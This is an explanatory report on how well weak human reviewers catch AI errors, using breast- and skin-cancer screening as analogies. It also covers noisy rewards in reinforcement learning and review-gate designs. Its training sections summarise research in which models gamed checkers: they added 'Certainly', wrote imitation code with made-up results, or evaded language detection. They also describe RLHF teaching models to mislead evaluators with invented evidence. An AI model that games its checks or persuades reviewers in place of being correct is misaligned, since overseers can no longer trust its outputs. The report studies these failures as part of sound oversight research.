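Clinics differ in the women they screen, which makes it hard to compare their radiologists. Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, avoided this by giving 28 Spanish radiologists the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. Seven of the radiologists seldom read mammograms or were still in training. They caught 84% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 44% of the women without cancer. The 21 routine readers caught 85%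 and wrongly flagged 34%. That puts d′ at about 1.1 for the first group and 1.4 for the second, with only a small difference in threshold. (The false alarm rates are so high partly because the real programme had already recalled about a third of the cancer-free women in the sample.)

Age had a different effect in the same study. Routine readers under 45 caught 90% of cancers and wrongly flagged 42% of the other women, while older readers caught 81% and flagged 32%. The two groups had similar d′, about 1.5 and 1.3, and differed mainly in threshold, with c at about −0.5 for the younger readers and −0.2 for the older ones.

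The evidence is less clear on whether reading more scans each year makes someone a better reader. Molins and colleagues found no significant difference between routine readers who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year and those who read fewer. Group Health Research Institute's *Time to raise how many mammograms radiologists must read?* (2011) describes a study of 120 American radiologists in which those who read more had fewer false alarms without missing more cancers, which is a difference in d′. Radiologists who concentrated on screening and saw fewer patients with symptoms had fewer false alarms but also found fewer cancers, which looks more like a higher threshold.

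*A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* lists eight studies that found no association between reading volume and catch rate, and five that found a positive one. For specificity, five studies found no significant association and five found a positive one. The American researchers nevertheless estimated that requiring at least 1,000 screening mammograms a year would spare more than 71,000 women a false alarm. They also warned that raising the minimum might lead some radiologists to stop reading mammograms.

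### Readers who are not specialists

England has used radiographers, who normally take the X-rays, to read mammograms since the 1990s. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of radiologists and radiographers in double reading mammograms*, compared 177 radiographers with 224 radiologists over a year in which they read 1.4 million mammograms. Radiographers found 7.53 cancers per thousand mammograms and recalled 5.2% of women, while radiologists found 7.84 and recalled 5.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no sign of a difference in d′ or threshold.

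Experience mattered in both professions. Readers with more than ten years' experience recalled 4.8% of women, while those with five years or less recalled 5.8%. The two groups found cancers at almost the same rate.

RSNA's *Trained Radiographers May Be a Solution for the Radiologist Shortage* (2022) explains that the radiographers have extensive postgraduate training in reading mammograms and meet the same quality standards as the radiologists. Both groups also take regular tests on sets of mammograms. The relevant expertise is in reading mammograms, and people can acquire it without first getting a medical degree.

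Shorter training may not be enough. In *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography*, radiographers with six months of training took a deliberately difficult test. Their median catch rate was 73.3% and their false alarm rate was 49.5%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. American radiologists reading the same films in ordinary practice had caught 13 of the 15 cancers and raised false alarms on 38.9% of the rest, a d′ of about 1.4. The gap is large, though the radiologists' figure is rough because it is based on only 15 cancers.

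A British survey is less favourable to teams with few doctors. Rajan and Sharma (2016), in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016*, asked 80 screening units about their recall rates at women's first screenings. Of the 39 units that replied, seven had rates of 10% or more. Consultant radiologists made up less than half of the reading team in six of those seven units, but in only seven of the other 32. These numbers are small, and the teams may also have differed in experience.

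Research on skin cancer shows a clearer difference, but the explanation is less certain. Physician assistants in the United States diagnose and treat patients with less training than doctors. UPMC's *Early Skin Cancer is More Accurately Diagnosed by a Dermatologist Than Other Providers* (2018) summarises a study by Laura Ferris and colleagues of 33,647 skin examinations. Physician assistants biopsied more than 39 pigmented spots for each melanoma they found, compared with just over 25 for dermatologists. They also found fewer melanomas in situ, the earliest stage, and about as many invasive melanomas as dermatologists did.

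The assistants probably had a lower d′, because a lower threshold alone should have led them to find more early melanomas. But their patients may also have had fewer melanomas. *JAMA Dermatology Study Fundamentally Flawed* (2018), a response from the assistants' professional association, AAPA, objects that the study included only 15 assistants and 15 dermatologists, all in offices affiliated with one university.

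A German study, *Impact of Patient's Age and Physician's Professional Background on the Number Needed* (Schreieder, Zenderowski and colleagues, 2024), found that university dermatologists' referrals led to fewer procedures per melanoma than those from office-based dermatologists and other doctors. The number also fell as patients got older. Melanoma is more common in older people, so their suspicious moles are more likely to be melanomas, and the number falls even though the doctors are no more skilled.

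The number of biopsies per melanoma also has to be judged against the harm of missing one. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* explains that a doctor who takes a biopsy whenever the chance of melanoma is above 5% is treating a missed melanoma as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By that standard, neither group's biopsies were worthwhile overall, since the dermatologists took about 24 that found no melanoma for each one that did, and the assistants took about 38. Both groups' biopsies were worthwhile at a 2% threshold, which allows 49 unnecessary biopsies for each melanoma found.

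### Fear of being sued

Smith-Bindman and colleagues suggested that American radiologists recall so many women partly because they fear lawsuits over missed cancers. Such fear would lower their threshold for recall without affecting d′. Studies of individual radiologists have not supported this explanation, though it is plausible.

Joann Elmore and colleagues asked American radiologists how much they worried about malpractice suits, then compared the answers with their recall rates. They found no direct association, according to AuntMinnie's *Part II*, an interview with two of the researchers. Elmore attributed this to nearly all of the radiologists being very worried, which left the survey with no unworried group for comparison. More than a third had considered giving up mammography because of malpractice, and Carl D'Orsi, the other researcher interviewed, thought all of them probably read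 defensively to some extent.

A study by Giess and colleagues also found no link between recall rates and malpractice concerns, risk aversion or stress from uncertainty. However, AuntMinnie's *Radiologist factors influence mammography recall rates* reports that radiologists with more than 20 years' experience were 57% less likely to recall a woman.

If nearly every American radiologist fears a lawsuit, the effect would show up only in comparisons with other countries. American radiologists' lower threshold compared with Danish radiologists fits this, but the two countries also train and monitor their readers differently. Fear also can't explain why the Americans' d′ was lower.

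D'Orsi also worried about software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. A radiologist who used it for legal protection would have to act on every mark, which would greatly increase recalls. One who rightly ignored a mark might later have to defend that decision in court. A reviewer who sees automatic warnings about an AI's answer could be in the same position if the organisation records those warnings.

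### What AI review has in common with screening

A mammogram reader and the volunteer who checks benefits advice both make quick judgements about many cases, nearly all of them sound. Even excellent readers raise mostly false alarms. In Copenhagen, about four in five of the women recalled at their first screening did not have cancer.

In both settings, the harm from false alarms is easy to overlook because it falls on people other than the reviewers. False alarms in American breast screening led to at least $1.6 billion of extra testing a year, according to the Group Health Research Institute, but the radiologists who raised them did not pay for it. Britain's programme sets targets for how many women are called back for more tests, as well as for how many cancers are detected, so it has to count false alarms. An organisation that records only the AI errors its reviewers catch has no count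 of their false alarms.

Blame probably influences people who review AI output too. But the malpractice studies don't show that the most worried people reject the most, so reassuring reviewers may not greatly reduce false rejections.

### Harmless flaws and overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis has a partial counterpart in AI review. Suppose an answer about housing payments gives last year's savings limit, but the client has no savings. A reviewer who rejects the answer has caught a real error, so this is not a false rejection in the usual sense. But the error would not have affected the client, who may now have to wait for another answer.

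Other flaws are harmless because of what happens later, just as a slow cancer is harmless if the patient dies of another cause first. The council may correct the wrong figure when it processes the claim, or the client may never use the flawed part of the advice.

Counting harmless flaws as failures can make a gate look much better than it is. The volunteer with d′ = 1 and a neutral threshold stops 35 of the 50 flawed answers in every thousand. If each flaw would do ten times as much harm as losing a good answer (C), the gate gains 53C before counting review time. But if only 20 of the 50 flaws would do that harm and the other 30 would do none, the volunteer stops about 14 harmful answers, worth 138C, and loses 21 answers with harmless flaws and 293 sound ones. The gate then loses about 176C. Auditors who checked only whether the caught errors were real would still confirm all 35.

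The resemblance has limits. Doctors can seldom tell which of their patients they have overdiagnosed, whereas someone who knows benefits law and the client's circumstances can often tell whether a mistake matters. A weak reviewer may lack that knowledge. Correcting a figure and keeping the rest of the answer is also much easier than treating a harmless tumour without side effects. A flaw that is harmless for one client may be serious for the next, so it can be worth reporting even when the answer is fit to use.

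### Where the analogy fails

In screening, a suspicious mammogram leads to further tests before anyone treats the woman for cancer. Welsh clinics recalled 36 women per thousand and cleared 26 of them. The clinic also learns from these tests how many of its alarms were false. At many AI review gates, the first reviewer's rejection is final, so a false alarm rate that is tolerable in screening could be ruinous there.

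On the other hand, each false alarm usually does less harm in AI review. In medicine, a false alarm may lead to a needle biopsy for a woman without cancer, while an AI can often rewrite a rejected answer in seconds. C depends heavily on what replaces the rejected answer, so medical figures for the harm of a false positive can't be used in its place.

Screening researchers can treat the disease as fixed while they compare reading methods, because looking for a tumour doesn't change it. People who study a review gate over several versions of an AI can't treat its failures as fixed, because developers can use reviewers' verdicts to train the AI. That training may change both how often the AI fails and what its failures look like.

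An AI can also repeat the same error across many cases. A radiologist who misses a cancer harms one woman, but an AI that has the wrong savings limit may give it to every client who asks. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a study of 22,673 screenings on three makes of machine, points to a similar risk in medicine, because an AI that reads one make badly could misread scans from every clinic that uses that make.

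Repetition can make weak reviewers more useful. Suppose each reviewer has only a 15% chance of spotting a wrong savings limit. If the error appears in 20 answers and a different reviewer independently checks each one, the chance that at least one will spot it is about 96%. Reporting it could protect every later client, but only if somebody investigates the report and corrects the AI. Repetition doesn't help if the reviewers all share the same mistaken belief about the rule, or if one person who doesn't know the limit reviews all 20 answers.

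The readers differ too. A less expert mammogram reader may be much better at reading mammograms than a typical non-expert reviewer is at checking AI output. Even readers in the American programme had a d′ of 2.4 at first screenings, while people checking AI output have scored between about 0.4 and 2 in experiments. Mammogram readers also look at the same kind of image thousands of times, while a reviewer of AI output may have to judge a legal answer, a letter and a spreadsheet in one morning.

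Medicine and AI oversight differ most in their evidence about outcomes. USPSTF's *Evidence Summary* draws on eight trials of mammography that could test whether offering screening reduced deaths. AI oversight has almost no comparable trials. Most experiments with reviewers measure whether their verdicts were right, not what happened to the people the output was meant for. A closer equivalent would randomly assign Citizens Advice clients to receive AI answers with or without review, then compare how many in each group, including those who gave up waiting, got the money they were entitled to.

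Evidence from medicine strongly supports judging a review gate by the outcomes for everyone whose answers pass through it. Screening programmes have repeatedly found many real abnormalities while doing little or no good overall. The evidence is moderate that less expert reviewers add false rejections even when they catch as many failures. Several studies of mammogram readers found this pattern, though all of those readers had some relevant training. The results from the English radiographers are good evidence against excluding people from review just because they lack a professional title. But none of these studies can provide d′, the failure rate or the ratio of L to C for an AI system, so an organisation has to measure those on its own work.

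## When rejections are used to train the AI

Developers can use reviewers' verdicts to train an AI as well as to decide which of its answers people see. A false rejection then teaches the AI to avoid a good answer, in addition to keeping that answer from people. Most of the evidence comes from automatic checkers, such as programs that compare a mathematical answer with a key or run code against tests, and much less comes from human reviewers.

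### Learning from accept and reject verdicts

In reinforcement learning, an AI model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version for language models, the model writes several answers to the same question, often eight. A checker gives accepted answers a reward of 1 and rejected answers a reward of 0. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the checker accepts all the answers or rejects all of them, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from that question.

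(Papers on this subject call an accepted answer a "positive", so what they call a false negative is a false rejection here, and what they call a false positive is a missed failure.)

### The learning threshold

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether wrong verdicts only slow learning down or can also reverse it. They assumed that errors are random, so that the checker rejects every failure with the same probability H and every good answer with the same probability F. A good answer then earns an average reward of 1 − F and a failure earns 1 − H. The difference is

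(1 − F) − (1 − H) = H − F

This is Youden's index, J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, s, so a good answer has an average advantage of J/s over a failure. If p is the chance that the model's answer to a question is a failure, then during training p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/s) [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the size of each training step. The last factor makes learning slow when nearly all answers are good or nearly all are bad, since there is little to compare. Every factor except J is positive, so J alone sets the direction. When J is above zero, failures become rarer. At zero the model drifts, and below zero failures take over.

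A checker can therefore misjudge many individual answers and still train the model, as long as it accepts good answers more often than bad ones, because random errors cancel out over many verdicts. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly 1/J times as long as it would with a perfect checker. However, the model can't learn a correct answer that it never produces. Many developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With that penalty, the failure rate settles above zero, so a bad checker can lower the final accuracy however long the training lasts.

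To check the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They randomly flipped some of the verdicts from an accurate set of tests. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| J | Failures rejected (H) | Good answers rejected (F) | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 40% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
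| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning matched the sign of J in every row. But the runs with errors had not caught up with the clean run when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that they eventually would.

In the two rows with J = 0.3, false rejections did less harm than missed failures, and Rad and colleagues conclude that missed failures are often the more damaging error. Their equation suggests that this depends on how often the AI fails. Learning is faster when s is small, which happens when the checker gives nearly every answer the same verdict. The model in the experiment failed 87% of the time at first, so a checker that made only false rejections rejected almost everything, and its rare acceptances had a large effect on learning. For an AI that fails 5% of the time, the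 equation implies that false rejections slow learning more than missed failures do. The experiment did not test a model that was already usually right.

### The same reviewer as a gate and as a teacher

For a reviewer with d′ = 1 and a neutral threshold, J is about 0.38 (0.69 − 0.31). In the model of random errors, this reviewer can teach an AI at any failure rate, though training takes about 2.6 times as long as with a perfect reviewer. Used as a gate, the same reviewer lowers net value when the failure rate is below 4.3%, assuming that stopping a failure is worth ten good answers. This contrast comes from comparing the two models. None of the experiments described here used the same reviewer in both ways.

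The two conditions differ because a gate acts on each verdict once, so a good answer that the reviewer rejects is lost. In training, a false rejection slightly lowers the chance of a good answer, and later verdicts raise it again. If the stakes are equal and review is free, a gate gains pH − (1 − p)F per output. This equals J/2 when half of the outputs are failures, so in that case a reviewer who can train the AI would also be useful as a gate, and vice versa.

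Training also takes many more verdicts than most gates produce. The Python experiment used about 164,000, with eight answers to each problem and two passes through the problems. At four minutes per verdict, a person would need almost 11,000 hours. Developers often collect fewer human judgements instead and train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate them. A reward model can average out random slips, but it will learn any mistake that most reviewers share.

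### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. In their main test, each question had a set probability of having all its verdicts reversed. With no reversals, the model's score, roughly the share of tests that its programs passed, rose from 0.49 to 0.89. With up to 20% of questions reversed, scores late in training were within one percentage point of that, and at 30% they were two points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of nearly three points. At 40%, the best score fell by about eight points.

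Reversing the verdicts on whole groups of answers does less damage than reversing verdicts on individual answers. When the researchers reversed 10% of individual verdicts, the best score fell by 3.6 points, compared with about one point for whole groups. Human reviewers who read answers one at a time will probably make errors more like the individual reversals, so the tolerance of 20% to 30% may be too optimistic for them.

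Plesner and colleagues also varied the two kinds of error separately, in a grid of 25 combinations. The table gives the best score for nine of them.

| Good answers rejected (F) | 5% of failures accepted | 30% accepted | 50% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

In the full grid, scores stayed at 0.86 or above unless both error rates were at least 40%. The grid can't show which error is worse. For each question, one random draw decided whether the checker would reject all the good work, and another decided whether it would accept all the bad work. If either happened without the other, every answer got the same verdict and the model learned nothing from the verdicts. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the training signal essentially unchanged, as the researchers point out. Each combination also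 had essentially one training run. Even in the bottom right cell, where J is zero, the score is far above its starting value, because a separate penalty for badly formatted answers stayed accurate and the model still learned from it to present its code properly.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, and that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, their model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicted slower improvement. In other experiments with random errors, models lost between 0.2 and 31 points.

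Most of the evidence also comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a version of Qwen. One Qwen model gained 21 points on a mathematics test after training with completely random rewards, and researchers still disagree about why. An improvement in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the checker taught it anything.

### Correct answers that automatic checkers reject

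Real checkers' false rejections are far from random. For example, a checker may not treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers typically reject about 7% to 14% of correct mathematical answers and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 226,000 answers that a widely used mathematics checker had rejected. Two larger AI models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found 199 correct. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the false rejection rate, F. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were words in an answer, formatting, and different notation for the same thing.

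These errors slowed learning most at the beginning. Early in training, the checker rejected every answer to about half of the questions, although every answer was actually wrong for only about 35%. The model learned nothing from the other 15% because all its answers to them received the same reward. Since a model rarely solves its hardest questions, rejecting one or two correct answers can remove the only examples it could have learned from.

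Xu and colleagues then added a small AI model that rechecked only the rejected answers. This raised average accuracy on four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another, and added about 6% to the training time. Most of the gain was on questions whose answers are hard to check, where the first model's score rose from 59% to 69%. Results on the other tests were mixed, and some scores fell slightly.

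### Errors that follow a pattern

An AI can learn to avoid whatever a checker rejects consistently, but it can't learn to avoid random rejections. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they knew the right answers. In one experiment, the checker rejected any correct answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly everything, but accuracy eventually recovered. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software.

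False rejections therefore delayed learning without lowering final accuracy much, but they changed how the AI wrote. Similarly, if reviewers reject correct answers for being blunt or unfamiliar in style, the AI could remain as accurate as before but learn to write the way they prefer.

Wrong acceptances did more damage in these experiments. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word and stopped improving at about 64% accuracy, compared with 86% with a perfect checker. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the model wrote imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell below 1%. The error rate at the start of training did not predict this collapse, because the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at first. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how often the model already produced the rewarded feature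 and whether that feature usually appeared in right or wrong answers.

Persistent errors don't always lead to collapse. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on a standard set of problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs always pass these tests. Other runs instead used about a hundred extra tests per problem. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, and in one model about half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. Yet that model scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems than it did when trained with the stronger tests. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training. The models seem to have collected rewards for mistakes they already made, without learning to make more. They had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so a stronger model or longer training might give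 different results.

In the arithmetic experiments, the AI always had a way to be both right and accepted despite the false rejections, but a person's misunderstanding may leave it no such way. If the volunteer has the wrong savings limit in mind, they will reject answers that give the right limit and accept answers that give the wrong one. J is then below zero on that question, and training will teach the AI the volunteer's mistake, even if J averages 0.38 across all questions.

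In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants' verdicts on the items that required knowledge of the accounting rules were wrong so often that J was about −0.5. That is a rough estimate from a handful of items, but an AI trained on such verdicts would probably get these items wrong more often.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes an AI more accurate or only more convincing. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Collecting human verdicts throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used substitutes. Reward models trained on people's judgements scored the answers, and programs earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied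 on simple tests of their own.

People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. With one of the reward models, people accepted 65% of wrong answers after training, up from 41%. Acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 points. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators were likely to try.

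In the theory of random errors, H and F stay the same while the AI learns. Here the catch rate fell because the AI's failures had changed, even though the reviewers had not. More recently, Gupta and Joshi describe a similar problem in training runs in medicine, where an AI judge scored answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

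Training on approval can also make a later review gate less useful, even if the AI never learns to mislead. Suppose 5% of answers are failures, half obvious and half subtle. Suppose also that the volunteer rejects 95% of the obvious failures, 43% of the subtle ones and 31% of good answers. At L = 10C, the gate gains about 50C per thousand answers. If training on the volunteer's verdicts then removes all the obvious failures but none of the subtle ones, the gate loses about 195C per thousand. The AI has improved, but the remaining failures are the kind the volunteer is worst at catching.

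### Training for legibility

If reviewers reject good work because they can't follow it, developers can train the AI to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to judge in limited time. They then trained small AI models to predict whether a solution was correct, and rewarded a larger model for solutions that were both correct and convincing to the small models. They also trained the larger model to write wrong solutions that would fool the small models, so that the small models would learn to catch subtle errors.

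As training progressed, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the honest solutions and less accurate at judging the deceptive ones, although only AI models had served as checkers in training. The same method could therefore make work easier for weak reviewers to check or failures harder for them to catch, depending on what the researchers asked the model to do.

The model trained for legibility also solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. Fewer false rejections can make up for this loss only if reviewers were rejecting more good answers than the model loses through legibility training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding the tax by training one model to find the answer and a second to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check, without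 changing the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a way to measure progress, partly by testing whether a weaker model can finish a stronger model's partial reasoning.

Kirchner's team rewarded solutions for being correct as well as convincing, which they could do because they already knew the answers. A developer who has only a weak reviewer's verdicts cannot tell correct answers from merely convincing ones, and may end up rewarding the merely convincing ones, as in the experiments on approval.

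## Review arrangements that reject less good work

A law or internal policy may require an organisation to have a person review its AI's outputs before they reach the public, even when only weak reviewers are available. The organisation can still choose which outputs the reviewers see, what evidence they have and what happens when they reject something. Most of the examples here use the volunteer with d′ = 1 and a neutral threshold, who rejects 69% of failures and 31% of good answers. In these examples, stopping one failure is worth as much as ten good answers (L = 10C).

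### Reviewing only the doubtful outputs

Suppose an AI fails 1% of the time, and a flag marks 100 of every 1,000 outputs as doubtful. If those 100 include eight of the ten failures, the failure rate among flagged outputs is 8%. The volunteer stops 5.5 of the eight failures and rejects 28 of the 92 good outputs, for a net gain of about 27C. Reviewing all 1,000 outputs would produce a net loss of about 236C. If each review also takes time worth a tenth of a good answer (0.1C), the gain falls to 17C and the loss grows to 336C.

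The volunteer's neutral threshold also suits the flagged outputs better. The best criterion, c, falls from about +2.3 at a 1% failure rate to +0.1 at 8%, so a threshold that is badly wrong at the lower rate is nearly ideal at the higher one.

For the volunteer to be useful, the flag has to raise the failure rate above the break-even rate of 4.3%. Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, measured how well a real flag does this. Their AI read news articles and judged whether each was positive, negative or neutral about a named person or organisation. Across four collections, the error rate in the least confident tenth of its judgements was 2.1 to 4.4 times the overall rate. That tenth therefore held 21% to 44% of the errors, well short of 80%. At a 1% failure rate, the volunteer would gain about 1C per thousand outputs with the best of these flags and lose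 about 16C with the worst. (The AI was wrong 8% to 20% of the time, and a flag might concentrate rarer errors more strongly.)

A flag has its own ROC curve, and the area under it roughly indicates how well the flag will perform. The table assumes bell curves of equal width, a 1% failure rate, and review of the most doubtful 10% of outputs.

| Area under the flag's curve | Failures flagged (of 10) | Failure rate among flagged outputs | Net value per 1,000 outputs |
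|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 3.3 | 3.3% | −7C |
| 0.81 | 4.8 | 4.8% | +4C |
| 0.86 | 5.9 | 5.9% | +11C |
| 0.94 | 8.0 | 8.0% | +27C |

Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 on Shi and colleagues' safety tasks. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a separate AI model trained to predict whether another model's answer is right. It scored about 0.86 on models whose answers it had trained on and 0.81 on thirteen new models. Its input included the name of the answering model and the benchmark each question came from, and removing both lowered its score by about 0.05. An organisation should test any such flag on its own questions before relying on it, because those questions don't come from a benchmark.

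The wording of an answer is a much poorer guide to whether it is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of several language models, found that they hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Outputs flagged for hedging would therefore fail only about twice as often as outputs overall.

### Learning to defer and confident errors

Ideally, an AI would pass a case to a person only when the person is likely to do better. Researchers call this learning to defer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces it to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. A simple flag depends only on how likely the AI is to be wrong, while a system that learns to defer also uses a model of the person's performance.

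Cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for the reviewer too. On a Slovenian news collection, Chatterjee and colleagues let a second AI model replace the first one's least confident judgements. It corrected 24 of the 90 wrong judgements but made 59 of the 126 right ones wrong. Selecting the least confident judgements had found plenty of errors, but the second model judged those cases too poorly to improve the results.

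In an experiment at Google DeepMind, human review improved accuracy when it was limited to the cases where the AI was least consistent. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI that searched the web and judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several online raters. The researchers then ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences with the least agreement, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, while using them for every sentence would have lowered it to 80.6%.

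This arrangement can miss errors that the AI makes with confidence. The 280 sentences contained about 111 of the AI's 236 errors, so no person reviewed the other 125. Reviewers who see only flagged cases can't notice a whole class of confident errors. An organisation can reduce this risk by adding a few random unflagged outputs to the review queue, and by flagging topics with serious consequences however confident the AI is.

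When to flag a case for review should depend on the consequences of an AI error. In the salmon study, Yu and colleagues set a much heavier penalty for missing a warm day than for a false alarm. With a perfect reviewer, a day that the classifier calls safe is worth reviewing if the chance of error is above 1%, but a day that it calls warm is worth reviewing only if that chance is above 33%. A more complex risk estimate, built from six kinds of signal, ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence but led to a higher average penalty (0.57 against 0.42 a day). It sent more days to review, partly because it was based on few past errors, which made risks as small as 1% hard to estimate.

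Choosing a good cut-off for flagging cases takes labelled examples. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), an AI judge keeps its verdict when confident and hands off the case when unsure. With 96 labelled cases for choosing the cut-off, it had to hand off a median of 32% of cases. With 384, it handed off 13% with no increase in risk.

### Requiring two rejections

A second reviewer can also reduce false rejections if the organisation rejects an answer only when both volunteers reject it. If the second volunteer doesn't know what the first decided, and their errors are independent, F and H are each squared. F falls from 0.31 to about 0.10 and H from 0.69 to about 0.48.

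| Rule | H | F | Break-even rate | Net value at 5% failures | Net value at 1% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 69% | 31% | 4.3% | +53C | −236C |
| Both must reject | 48% | 10% | 2.0% | +149C | −46C |
| Both must reject, but the second repeats the first's verdict half the time | 58% | 20% | 3.3% | +101C | −141C |
| Either can reject | 90% | 52% | 5.5% | −43C | −426C |

The net values are per thousand outputs and leave out reviewers' time. When two rejections are required, the second volunteer reads only the answers the first rejected, which limits the extra time. At a 5% failure rate, that is 328 answers in a thousand. Letting either volunteer reject an answer makes results worse at both failure rates, even though it feels safer.

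Much of this gain comes from raising the threshold for rejecting an answer, which one reviewer could do alone. But a single volunteer who raised it enough to reject only 10% of good answers would catch 38% of failures, while the pair catch 48%, so the second opinion adds some information.

Requiring a second rejection lets more failures through. Of the 50 failures in a thousand answers, 26 get past the pair, compared with 15 for one volunteer. At this 5% failure rate, requiring a second rejection is worthwhile only if stopping a failure is worth less than keeping 19 good answers. If failures are more serious than that, the organisation would do better to act on the first rejection.

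Reviewers who share a mistaken belief will reject the same good answers, which can limit the benefit of adding more reviewers. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* when they had one AI model repeatedly judge solutions to problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. They wanted to reject no more than 5% of the valid solutions. Rejecting a solution only when all 16 judgements were against it caught 20% of the invalid ones. Choosing the best number of votes required for rejection raised this to 38%, but increasing the number of judgements from 16 to 64 brought no further improvement.

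A second reviewer with a different background should therefore be more useful than one with the same training and notes. For the same reason, a second AI is an imperfect substitute for a person. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between two AI models' errors, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's.

### Better evidence for reviewers

Flags and second opinions work around a weak reviewer's low d′, but better evidence can raise it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a tool they built for reviewing debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. If a company that bought a debt sues over it and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment. Court staff must first check more than a dozen legal requirements, in about four minutes per case.

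The reviewers in this study checked companies' paperwork, not AI output, but the task is similar because most cases have no serious defect. The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and had each review 12 cases, with or without the tool. Both groups had the same checklist of requirements and ten minutes per case. For each requirement, the tool finds relevant passages in the case files, confirms that they appear there, and recommends a verdict with links to them.

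Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster. The table gives their catch and false rejection rates for three groups of defects, and the d′ calculated from those rates.

| Effect of the defect | Cases with it (of 204) | H, without and with tool | F, without and with tool | d′, without and with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment should be refused | 11 | 73%, 82% | 18%, 9% | 1.5, 2.3 |
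| Amount should be reduced | 18 | 61%, 94% | 7%, 9% | 1.8, 2.9 |
| Paperwork needs amending | 44 | 86%, 89% | 31%, 18% | 1.6, 2.1 |

For defects that should have led to a refusal, the tool halved false rejections and raised the catch rate from 73% to 82%. At L = 10C, these two changes would lower the break-even rate from 2.4% to 1.1%. The catch rates are much less certain than the false rejection rates, since the increase comes from a single case.

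The students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but they sometimes followed wrong recommendations that unaided students would have resisted. The tool alone was nearly as accurate as students using it, and the study was too small to establish that people added anything. A year-long study in the court is planned.

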